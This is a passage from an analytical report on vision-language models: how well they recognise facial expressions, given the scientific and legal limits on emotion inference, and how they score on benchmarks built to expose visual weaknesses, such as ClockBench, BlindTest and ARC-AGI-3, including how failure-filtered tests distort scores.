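Live video is harder still, because the user may change the request halfway through. In EgoUseBench's online setting, 45.7% of the failures by two of the agents, Terra and DeepSeek, came from settling on a target before the user's meaning was clear or from pursuing the old target after the request had changed.

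## Human expressions: reading faces

It is easier to check whether a model has drawn a box around a face correctly than whether the person is happy, because the picture shows where the face is but not what the person feels. Since at least 2015, researchers and companies have forecast that phones, cars and other devices would soon read their users' emotions. By 2026, free models could label some expressions about as consistently as psychologists do. But by then Microsoft had stopped selling emotion detection to most customers, and the European Union had banned it in workplaces and schools.

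### Movements, labels and feelings

"Emotion recognition" can mean detecting a facial movement, labelling the expression or inferring what the person feels. If a camera films a student lowering their brow during a maths lesson, the first task is to report the lowered brow, and the second is to choose a word for the expression, such as "angry". The third is to work out the student's actual state, which might be anger, concentration or trouble seeing the board.

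Psychologists use a standard system to describe facial movements, the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman's team developed in 1978. It divides expressions into action units, such as number 4 (lowering the brow) and number 12 (pulling up the corners of the lips). People needed 100 hours of training to become certified coders and took five minutes to code one minute of video (De La Cruz, 2017, *How Affectiva's Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence*). Developers train a network on these codings until it identifies the same action units as the coders.

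*Facial-R1* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 67.4% for its model at detecting 12 facial movements, called action units, in BP4D, a standard test. The F1 score falls when a program misses real movements or reports false ones. If coders mark a raised brow in 100 frames and a program also reports one in 100 frames, but only 67 of the frames match, its F1 score is 67%. The program has missed 33 raised brows and falsely reported 33 others. The paper's model scored only slightly below the best, so detecting the full range of movements was far from solved in late 2025, though an obvious smile is much easier to detect.

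People label a photograph of a face by picking a word from a list, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, sometimes with contempt. A specialised classifier learns to reproduce their choices. A vision-language model's training already includes many captioned faces, so it can often choose from a list in the prompt without further training.

Feelings are the hardest to get labels for, because only the person in the picture can report them, and nobody asked the people in most photographs on the web. Laboratory researchers sometimes arrange an event and assume it causes a certain emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1983 experiment in which researchers gave babies a biscuit and then took it away. The babies scowled, and the researchers took this as anger. Years later, members of the same team concluded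 that these facial movements went with distress in general.

Commercial systems often combine all three tasks. NPR's *Will Our Screens Soon Be Able Read Our Emotions* (2015) describes a demonstration in which Affectiva's program found a volunteer's face, located her eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, tracked their movements, and matched those movements to an emotional state. A coder could check the tracking frame by frame, but the match to an emotion assumed that each movement has a fixed meaning.

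### Forecasts of machines that know how people feel

The most carefully prepared forecast is a 20-year research roadmap from the Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, and AAAI, an association of AI researchers. More than 100 people worked on it for a year, according to *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (Wright, 2019). Its long-term aims include natural interaction through speech, gestures and facial expressions.

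The text, published as CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that companies had already deployed tools for detecting smiles and frowns. It sets these milestones for emotions:

- Within 5 years (2024), AI systems reason about how their actions affect people emotionally.
- Within 10 years (2029), they predict a person's emotions after watching them at work, at play or in training for as little as 30 seconds.
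- Within 15 years (2034), they anticipate how a team interaction or someone's personal history might affect that person.

The roadmap was also an argument for research funding, so these milestones are partly goals. It gives no probabilities and no rule for deciding whether a system has met a milestone.

Business forecasts were bolder. In a talk that NPR broadcast in 2015, Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist who co-founded Affectiva, said that all our devices would have an "emotion chip" in five years. In June 2017, De La Cruz quoted her as expecting the same in three to five years. The research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2022 personal devices would know more about a person's emotional state than their own family. Gartner (2019) also predicted that by 2024 AI identification of emotions would influence more than half of the online advertisements people see.

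Nobody appears to have scored these forecasts, and the contests described earlier included no questions about facial expressions. The claim the forecasts share, that reading expressions would become a routine feature of everyday devices, can still be tested.

El Kaliouby's version did not come true. Emotion chips had not become standard by 2020 or 2022, and people do not expect a phone to react when they frown at it. Anyone can now give a photograph to a general vision-language model and ask about the expression, which is part of what she described. But she imagined devices that watched all day without being asked and noticed, for example, that their owner had not laughed since Monday.

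Testing Gartner's forecast about families would require an experiment. For example, people could record their feelings several times a day while a phone and a relative each guessed them. The phone might detect a tense voice well, but the relative would know the context, such as a job interview the day before. Gartner proposed no such test, and the reasons it gave were mainly the spread of voice assistants and the existence of prototypes. Its advertising forecast is also hard to test, because Gartner didn't specify how much "influence" would be enough.

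These forecasters also had a commercial interest. Affectiva sold emotion software, and Gartner sells advice to technology companies. El Kaliouby's main evidence for progress was the 2.9 million videos of faces that Affectiva had collected from 75 countries by 2015. More videos help a program to recognise a smile, but it can't learn from them when a smile means happiness unless the people filmed also report how they felt.

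Rosalind Picard, the MIT researcher who wrote the book *Affective Computing*, listed the main criticisms of the field in *Affective computing challenges* (2003). One was that people express emotions in such individual and variable ways that there is little hope of recognising them accurately.

A market for the technology survived in cars. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva for $73.5 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Emotion detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*. In its trade-show brochure *Affectiva Emotion Sensing AI CES 2026* (2025), Smart Eye still says its software could detect angry drivers and bored passengers. The brochure shows that the product is for sale, but not that it works or that many cars have it.

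### Posed faces and everyday photographs

Early collections of facial expressions, such as CK+, mostly show people posing in a laboratory, with good lighting and the face towards the camera. AffectNet and RAF-DB contain everyday photographs from the web, in which faces may be blurred, turned away or partly covered.

A general model can label everyday faces more accurately than posed ones. In results collected by *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025), GPT-4V chose the recorded label for 70% of the posed pictures in CK+, compared with 76% of the everyday pictures in RAF-DB and 43% of those in the eight-emotion version of AffectNet. Because the two everyday datasets differ by 33 points, a forecast of accuracy on everyday faces has to specify the dataset.

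*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest test of general models that year. It gave 20 models 11,072 pictures from four datasets and listed the possible labels in the prompt. Random guessing would score between 12.5% and 14.3%.

| Dataset | Best model | Its accuracy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | InternVL3-38B | 78.7% | 23.1% |
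| FERPlus | LLaVA-Next-Llama3-8B | 72.3% | 35.1% |
| AffectNet | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.5% | 13.3% |
| SFEW 2.0 | LLaVA-Next-34B | 48.0% | 18.3% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash had the best overall accuracy, 61.6%. Most models scored above 80% on happy faces, but the best score on contempt was about 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare emotions are also rare in the training data. People may also disagree more about what contempt looks like, which would lower even a perfect model's scores.

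The GPT-5 results look like a fault in the test or in the way the model answers. GPT-4o did equally badly. It scored at most about 2% on every emotion except neutral, so it must have answered "neutral" to nearly everything. The blurry pictures that Zhang and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 86% on happy faces in the same pictures. OpenAI may have trained its models to avoid judging people's faces, or the prompt may have suited them badly.

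In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), GPT-4o averaged 90% on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, while people averaged 71%. The test shows only the eye region of a face and asks for the word that best describes the person's mental state. The combined answers of a crowd of people still beat the AI's. The test dates from 2001, so the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Its photographs show posed expressions, so a correct answer is an agreed interpretation of the face and may not be what the person felt.

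Models trained for this task usually score higher than general ones. The model in *Facial-R1* reached 65.2% on AffectNet. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, compiled 138 results from different systems and found that models built on language held only one of the 54 top-three places. Specialised training may help a model see faces better, but it can also teach the model how one dataset's labellers tend to answer.

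Models can also rely on shortcuts. *Reading Smiles* (2025) had GPT-4o record features such as eyebrow position, open eyes and visible teeth along with its emotion labels, to find out which features were associated with which labels. A model that treats visible teeth as a sign of happiness will label most holiday photographs correctly but misread someone baring their teeth in pain. The paper warns that AffectNet pictures may have been in the models' training data, which makes their scores less informative.

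### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose a dataset records one person's label for each photograph, and a second person from the same group chooses the same label 65% of the time. A model that always gives the most popular label for each face can match the recorded labels more than 65% of the time, because an individual sometimes chooses an unusual label.

If two people agree on a photograph's label 65% of the time, a model can match the recorded label at most about 81% of the time. Let p be the share of people who would choose the most popular label for a given photograph. A model that always chooses that label matches the recorded one with probability p. Two people both choose it with probability p², and they may also agree on a less popular label, so the average of p² over all the photographs is at most 0.65. The average of p is therefore at most √0.65, or about 0.81.

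A model that scored 90% on this dataset would have to know more than how people in general label each face. It might have learned that one labeller handled most of the film stills and called every wide-eyed face "fear". Knowing this would raise its score on the dataset but would not help it with a new face. Even a score of 80% would show only that the model can predict what people call an expression. If the recorded label were a vote among ten people, the limit would be higher, because one unusual answer affects a vote less.

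Raters disagree more when the list of emotions is longer. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 computer-generated portraits as test pictures. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. For one portrait, their ratings for relief were 7, 0, 0 and 3.

The study measures agreement with a weighted kappa. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two sets of ratings to the average squared difference expected by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Agreement between two experts averaged only 0.20 across all 40 emotions and reached 0.47 on the five they agreed about most (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude).

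An earlier evaluation on these portraits concluded that vision-language models were on average hardly better than guessing. One of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 on the five main emotions with that prompt, and 0.43 on the same pictures with another prompt that did not fix the number.

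Hallmen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, in two ways. They first had each model write out its ratings. They then asked a separate question about each emotion ("Does this face express anger?") and ranked the portraits by the probability the model gave to "yes". They converted these ranks to ratings from 0 to 7, giving each rating to the same proportion of portraits as the experts had.

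| Compared on the five main emotions | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Eleven models' written ratings and one expert | 0.43 |
| Two experts | 0.47 |
| Eleven models' "yes" probabilities and one expert | 0.55 |
| Average of three experts and the fourth | 0.56 |

When measured by "yes" probabilities, every model agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. The lower score from written answers may be closer to everyday use, since someone who asks a chatbot for a description gets a written answer. The gain from using probabilities was also small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed expressions.

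The people in these portraits do not exist, so nobody felt any relief, and the experts' labels describe only how the faces looked. A model can therefore match the experts on every portrait without inferring what anyone feels.

### Do faces show what people feel?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six common emotions to see whether people reliably make the expected expression when they feel an emotion, such as scowling when angry, and whether that expression is specific to the emotion, so that a scowl indicates anger. An app that infers anger from a scowl needs both to be true.

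Researchers found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for scowling to be a reliable sign of anger. Barrett says it happens about 25% of the time in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. People also scowl when concentrating. How specific each expression is to a particular emotion remains largely unknown because many studies did not report it.

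An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a person is angry in 500 of 10,000 moments, and scowls in 25% of those and 5% of the other 9,500. That gives 125 angry scowls and 475 others. A camera that detected every scowl perfectly and reported anger each time would be right in 125 of 600 cases, or 21%, and would miss 375 of the 500 angry moments, and better movement detection could not fix either problem.

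Smiles have the same difficulty. Many researchers regarded the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone when they smiled, and having an audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did.

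Posed expressions match the expected patterns better than spontaneous ones. When researchers asked students in several countries to show anger or fear, the students made fairly similar faces. Barrett and colleagues think this similarity may reflect shared beliefs about what emotions look like. If so, a model trained on posed photographs learns those beliefs, and a high score on other posed photographs doesn't show that it would work on people going about their day.

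The limited evidence from small, remote societies also counts against universal expressions. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little sign of universal interpretations among the Hadza of Tanzania. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in such societies during emotional events, so nobody knows how often their faces would fit the expected patterns.

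Most of the replies propose adding information beyond the face. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue that people express emotions with movements of the whole body, which a still picture of a face leaves out. In *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025) give the example of a child who sees a parent react to a spider and can use the parent's posture and the spider itself to interpret the parent's expression. El Kaliouby also told De La Cruz's audience that Affectiva would next combine faces with gestures and tone of voice.

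Context can make a scowl much more informative. If the person in the invented example is having an argument and is angry half the time, 10,000 moments contain 1,250 angry scowls and 250 scowls without anger, so a scowl now indicates anger 83% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from knowing about the argument, since the face and the detector are the same as before.

Other researchers think the face itself carries more information than the six traditional expressions suggest. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* accepts that facial expressions match feelings moderately at best, but suggests that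 spontaneous reactions to a product may be more informative than expressions in laboratory experiments.

These findings are compatible with much of what Barrett and colleagues claim, including that facial movements carry information and that their meaning depends on context. A link that is clear across 45,000 videos can still be too weak for an employer to use in judging whether one worker is angry. The remaining disagreement is about how accurate a system could become with enough information about the person and the situation.

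Context also makes it easier to confuse labels with feelings. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people rated photographs of actors with and without a description of the scene, and their judgements of the emotion changed with the scene. A vision-language model given the same descriptions might learn to adjust its labels in the same way and agree more often with the raters. But the actors were portraying scenes, so this agreement would not show that the model had identified anyone's feelings.

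Some uses avoid the problem because the system only has to respond usefully. IT World Canada describes a demonstration at an MIT symposium in which a computer kept changing the name "Abotu" to "About". A mouse that measured how hard the user squeezed it could signal the computer to turn the correction off. The designers could then check whether typing became easier, without deciding whether the user had felt anger, frustration or boredom.

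### Withdrawal and prohibition

Microsoft once sold a service, the Emotion API, that identified eight states from faces, including contempt and neutral. Barrett and colleagues quote its description, which said that particular expressions communicated these emotions "cross-culturally and universally". Microsoft later abandoned that position. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, it cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the fact that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across uses, regions and groups of people.

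New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the feature. Microsoft also withdrew detection of smiles, facial hair, age and gender, because customers could use this information to stereotype people or deny them services. Smile detection was one of the easier skills on the list, so accuracy was not the only concern. The company kept the technology for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind users.

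The withdrawal removed one convenient product, but a developer who wants emotion labels can still download one of the open-weight models that Hallmen and colleagues tested and run it without anyone's permission.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover shops, advertising or private homes, although other rules in the Act apply to emotion recognition there.

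The Act's introductory text roughly distinguishes facial movements from feelings. Detecting an obvious smile or frown doesn't count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Pain and tiredness count as physical states rather than emotions, so a lorry company may use a camera that warns a driver who is falling asleep. If the company used the same camera to record which drivers seemed resentful, it would probably break the law.

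Several of the forecast uses are now illegal or legally doubtful in the EU. The 2019 roadmap described software that would model students' emotional states and alert the teacher when someone lost interest. El Kaliouby described a learning app that would detect confusion or boredom. The roadmap's 2029 milestone mentions people at work and in training, where European law now allows such systems only for medical or safety reasons. A forecaster in 2019 who considered only technical progress would have missed these legal limits.

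### Cheap labels and unmeasured feelings

Labelling common expressions is already cheap, but the quality is modest. In Zhang and colleagues' test, models from three suppliers (Google's Gemini, LLaVA and InternVL) scored within about a point of each other overall, and all of them disagreed with the recorded label on about two pictures in five. LLaVA and InternVL are open-weight, and the InternVL model, with 8 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a good laptop. The skill therefore meets the test for being commoditised.

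Detecting the full range of facial movements is still unsolved, although obvious smiles are easy. Progress is measurable because trained coders can replay a video and check whether a muscle moved. A forecaster could reasonably extrapolate from earlier F1 scores on BP4D for a year or two, after checking how often the coders agree with each other.

There may be no correct answer to check a system's guesses about feelings against. The best available evidence is what people report about their own feelings, but someone may not know whether they are angry or only tired, and may not want to tell an employer. Before anyone can judge whether the roadmap's 2029 milestone has been met, someone has to decide whose report counts and how closely a prediction must match it. Otherwise, a system could appear to meet the milestone by agreeing with observers who were also guessing.

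## Visual tests designed to be hard for AI models

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have built benchmarks from tasks chosen because vision-language models get them wrong. The questions have clear answers that anyone can check, such as whether two circles overlap, and most of the tasks are easy for people.

Each of these benchmarks is also an implied forecast. Someone who publishes a test on which the best model scores 13% is suggesting that the weakness will last long enough to be worth measuring. The forecasts had no dates or probabilities, so nobody can compute Brier scores for them, but later results give some idea of how fundamental each weakness was.

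### The tests and their first scores

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. One problem is to pick which of two marked points is closer to the camera, and another is to pick the real photograph out of four pictures. People answer most of the questions at a glance and average 95.7%. GPT-4V scored 51.3%, while random guessing gives 38.1%, so the model closed about 23% of the gap between guessing and human performance.

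In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) used even simpler pictures. The seven tasks in their BlindTest benchmark include counting the places where two lines cross, naming the letter inside a red oval, and counting circles that overlap like the Olympic rings. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 77.8%, and the four main models averaged 58.1%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

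ZeroBench (Roberts, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) has 100 difficult, mostly multi-step questions about pictures. It excludes questions that existing models could answer, and all 20 models evaluated in the paper scored 0%.

ClockBench, also from 2025, tests whether models can read analog clocks. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to decide whether the clock shows a possible time. If it does, the model reports the hours, the minutes and anything else on the dial, such as the date. Further questions require it to add minutes, turn a hand or convert the time to another time zone. The benchmark has 180 clock designs and 720 questions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

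The table also includes ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Test | Task | People | Best model at first | Best 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (2024) | Judge depth, match points, spot fakes | 95.7% | 51.3% (GPT-4V) | – |
| BlindTest (2024) | Count and trace simple shapes | 100% (expected) | 77.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the 2025 version) | – |
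| ZeroBench (2025) | Answer hard questions about pictures | – | 0% | – |
| ClockBench (2025) | Read clocks with hands | about 90% | 13.3% | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High, March) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | all games solvable | under 1% | 79% standard set-up, 100% adapted set-up (November) |

The papers differ on how deep the weakness seems to go. Fu and colleagues wrote that these perceptual abilities had not yet "emerged" in general models. But they found that specialised vision programs did far better on the same questions, and proposed using them to teach the general models. One such program judged depth correctly 97.6% of the time, compared with 59.7% for GPT-4V. These results suggest that training could close the gap.

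The first version of Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' paper compared the models' vision at best to a short-sighted person's, and at worst to that of an intelligent blind person making educated guesses. Willison (2024) disliked this framing because the paper based such a broad claim on seven mostly geometric tasks. ClockBench was more cautious and left open whether scaling up existing methods would be enough.

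BLINK's gap had already begun to close by the time the conference paper came out. The paper lists GPT-4o at 59.0%. The improvement was uneven across skills, so a forecast for "visual perception" as a whole would have been little use to someone who needed a model to count objects. GPT-4o picked out the real photograph 86% of the time, up from 30% for GPT-4V, and matched points between two photographs 72% of the time, up from 37%. But it scored lower than GPT-4V at counting (52%, down from 61%) and at judging which pictures look alike (65%, down from 83%).

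### Why the models failed

The image encoder is one possible cause. Training on captions may do little to make an encoder record a gap of a few pixels between two circles. If the encoder discards the gap, no language model can recover it.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models. They averaged the encoder's patch vectors for each picture and trained a linear classifier on the averages. The classifier correctly identified whether two circles overlapped, or how many times two lines crossed, at least 99.4% of the time. It was as accurate with vectors taken after the projector. When the full models answered the same questions in words, they scored between 33% and 84%.

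So the detail had reached the language model, which failed to use it. This undercuts the paper's original comparison to short-sightedness, at least for these two tasks. But extracting the detail took training on the right examples. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled pictures for a single question, and when it was trained only on circles that were far apart or clearly overlapping, it did poorly on close ones.

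Comparisons of model size give conflicting evidence. In one, two LLaVA-OneVision models share the same encoder, but the one with a 72-billion-parameter language model identified circled letters far better than the one with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. This suggests that the language model is what limits performance.

But a larger language model did not help with reading measuring instruments. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) introduced MeasureBench, which uses pictures of pressure gauges, rulers, thermometers, clocks and other instruments. Three Qwen2.5-VL models with encoders of equal size and language models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% on real photographs. Perhaps a very small language model makes poor use of the encoder's output, but extra size stops helping beyond a few billion parameters.

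Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on MeasureBench, read the instrument correctly in 30.2% of the real photographs. It named the correct unit 96% of the time but the correct value only 31% of the time. It read 80% of digital displays correctly, compared with 32% of dials. The models could recognise a pressure gauge and read the letters "psi" on it, but they often misjudged where the needle pointed.

Low resolution is another possible cause, since shrinking a picture can erase a narrow gap, but making BlindTest's pictures up to three times as wide usually made little difference. Moving the shapes apart helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% when they overlapped to 100% when they were separated, so its difficulty was with crowded shapes.

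Captions may also leave out what models need to learn. Someone posting a photograph of a clock writes "antique clock on the mantelpiece" and rarely adds that it shows 4:37, because anyone can see that. A model that learns from such captions gets little practice at connecting the angle of the hands with a time. It may instead learn that clocks show 10:10, the usual setting in advertisements. On MeasureBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock pictures.

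Image generators show the same bias. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four generators for clocks showing particular times. Fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands within 6° of the correct position (one minute for the minute hand), and many showed 10:10. This is consistent with the explanation about captions, but testing it directly would require retraining a model on the same photographs with the times added to the captions.

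Finally, a model can guess from language or from familiar patterns. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo is so common in its training data. Similarly, models counted the rows and columns of a grid much better when each cell contained a word, as in ordinary tables, although the words should make no difference to counting. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26% to 53%.

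Fu and colleagues showed that high benchmark scores can hide weak visual perception. They had GPT-4V describe each picture in detail, then gave only the description to a text-only version of GPT-4. On MMBench, a popular benchmark of the time, the text-only model beat GPT-4V by 5.7 percentage points. On MMMU's exam questions it scored 47.2%, about 10 points below GPT-4V. On BLINK it did no better than chance. High scores on the older benchmarks had mostly required a good description, but descriptions rarely include the details BLINK tests, such as which of two points on a kitchen worktop is closer to the camera.

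### What raised the scores

The best score on ClockBench, a test of 180 clocks, rose from 13.3% in 2025 to 50.6% in March 2026. Part of this rise may come from changes to the test or its scoring, since the leaderboard later listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out months before ClockBench, at 18.9%. But the rise is too large for such changes to explain most of it.

Even the newer models sometimes made large errors. Stanford HAI reports that when models got the time wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, while the median for people was three minutes. An answer on a 12-hour dial can be at most six hours off, so random guesses would have a median error of three hours. When the weakest models were wrong, they were therefore typically about as far off as random guesses.

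Longer reasoning had seemed a natural remedy, because it had worked so well in mathematics. The early results on visual tests were poor:

| Test | Without long reasoning | Related model with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 72.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking: 71.6% |
| BlindTest | Qwen2-VL-72B: 54.1% | QVQ: 42.5% |
| ClockBench | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct: 39.4% | Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking: 14.4% |
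| ClockBench | GPT-5 Chat: 32.8% | GPT-5 High: 11.1% |

The models in these pairs may differ in training as well as in reasoning, so comparing them can't show that reasoning caused the worse performance. The BAAI team made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in six models. Reasoning made little difference, and some models did slightly worse with it on.

One of Gemini's answers suggests why. Shown eight overlapping circles, Gemini answered seven, wrote that it would count again to be sure, and got seven again. It was reasoning in words about its first impression of the picture. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a benchmark of harder perception puzzles, found that step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat but still depended on that first impression. The paper suggests letting models inspect the image repeatedly.

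Cropping the image more than doubled a model's accuracy at finding tiny controls on a screen. It should also help with reading the fine marks on a ruler. A large gain is less likely on overlapping circles, because they already fill much of the picture.

Training on similar items has the most direct evidence. The BAAI team wrote software that draws gauges and clocks with random, known readings. Reinforcement learning on these pictures greatly improved a model's score on the artificial images in MeasureBench, but improved its score on real photographs less. Stanford HAI describes a similar experiment, published in *IEEE Internet Computing* in 2025, in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images got better at reading familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

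No published comparison separates the causes of GPT-5.4's jump on ClockBench. Better training data is the most plausible main cause, since software can easily draw millions of labelled clocks. More reasoning may also have helped once the model's initial reading of the dial became more accurate.

By November 2026, some models read clocks well enough for researchers to use them in evaluating image generators, though the researchers did not fully trust them. Güzelant and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the clocks their image generator drew, because both had done well on ClockBench. They also used a specialised clock-reading program and three people, since vision-language models are known to be unreliable at precise geometry. The generator's measured accuracy ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the evaluation method. Some of that spread may be because the people read only a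 subset of the clocks.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a near-zero score can become out of date. Its games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%.

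By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a set-up adapted for the company's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. A March forecast of 80% by the end of the year would have been about right for the standard set-up but 20 points too low for the adapted one.

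As with ARC-AGI-2, this progress is poor evidence about vision, because a model can read the grids as numbers without using its image encoder. The test's software supplies each frame of 64 by 64 cells as numbers, and converting them to a picture is optional.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had argued that the earlier ARC puzzles assume a model can already identify the shapes it has to reason about. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model can explore and learn rules. Measuring how well it sees would require running the same games with screenshots only and comparing the two scores.

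### How choosing failures distorts the scores

A test made up of tasks that models fail makes them look worse than they are. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues left ordinary eye charts out of "Vision language models are blind" partly because GPT-4o already did very well on them. That was reasonable, since a test that models pass can't reveal a weakness, but it means the word "blind" in the title describes performance on a set of tasks that excludes an actual eye test.

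ZeroBench applied the filter to individual questions, which distorts scores even more. As in Alexander's test of GPT-3, some failures disappear by chance when the model tries again. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 800 questions and a 10% chance for each of another 200, so it averages 74%. The testers run it once and keep only the questions it gets wrong, about 80 of the easier ones and 180 of the harder ones. The model's score on this new 260-question benchmark is 0%.

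Running the same model again should produce about 72 correct answers on the 80 easier questions and 18 on the 180 harder ones, for a score of 35%. If the model then improves a little, readers may attribute the whole rise to that improvement. ZeroBench's questions were meant to be hard from the start, so the effect there is probably much smaller than in this example.

The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a set of tasks that included clocks and gauges. On ClockBench, GPT-4o scores 5%. The Decoder took the low ClockBench scores as a sign that the new test was much harder and that clock reading had not improved much. The first conclusion is sound, but scores from two different tests can't show whether clock reading improved.

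Later scores can also exaggerate improvement because, once a benchmark is famous, developers know which kind of failure it tests for and can generate training pictures of that kind. The experiments with artificial clocks and gauges show that such training can raise a score faster than it improves the skill on real photographs. ClockBench publishes only a small sample of its questions, which makes it harder to train on the exact items, but companies can still generate their own clock images.

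BLINK is less exposed to this problem than ZeroBench because most of its tasks come from decades of earlier work on computer vision. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that a model could not solve from a detailed caption, but they did not filter out questions that a particular model had answered.

The weaknesses are real despite this objection. An engineer who needs a model to read pressure gauges should care that the best one read fewer than a third of the dials correctly in 2025, whatever the BAAI team's reasons for choosing that subject. But it is a mistake to treat the figure as a measure of how well models see in general, or to assume that an easily found weakness will be slow to fix. A forecaster can reduce both errors by asking for results on new questions from the same source, and on a similar task that developers have had less reason to practise.

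### A broader test, and the questions that came next

A test can also produce low scores without targeting a particular visual failure. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) examines whether models return the kinds of output that a request calls for. Its 893 requests involve text, images, audio, video and documents. One asks for an omelette recipe read aloud, and another for an explanation of plate tectonics with a diagram and a video.

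The main score is an F1 score for whether a model returns the requested types of output, regardless of whether the content is correct. If a request calls for text, an image and a video and the model returns only text, it has returned nothing unnecessary but only one of the three types, so it scores 50% on that request. Across all requests, GPT-5.4 scored highest of five models with 34.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest with 15.6.

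These scores don't mean that the models saw badly, because most of them could produce only text and none could produce audio or video. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero on the 37% of requests whose input files it could not accept. When Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, the models produced 71% of the requested outputs. The three were not all among the models tested earlier, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the weakness came from what companies had connected to their models, so next year's score will depend largely on product decisions.

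In the February 2026 interview with Scallan, Aishwarya Agrawal says that when she helped create the VQA dataset in 2015, researchers mostly tested whether a program could sort pictures into fixed categories, such as cats and dogs. VQA let people ask anything about a photograph, as a blind user might. She says performance on it has improved by about 25% over ten years, and she regards the basic perception skills it tested as settled.

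A month later, the best model on ClockBench was still misreading half the clocks. Both assessments can be right, because people seldom ask about the angles and gaps in a photograph. Agrawal doesn't discuss needles, crossing lines or overlapping circles in the interview.

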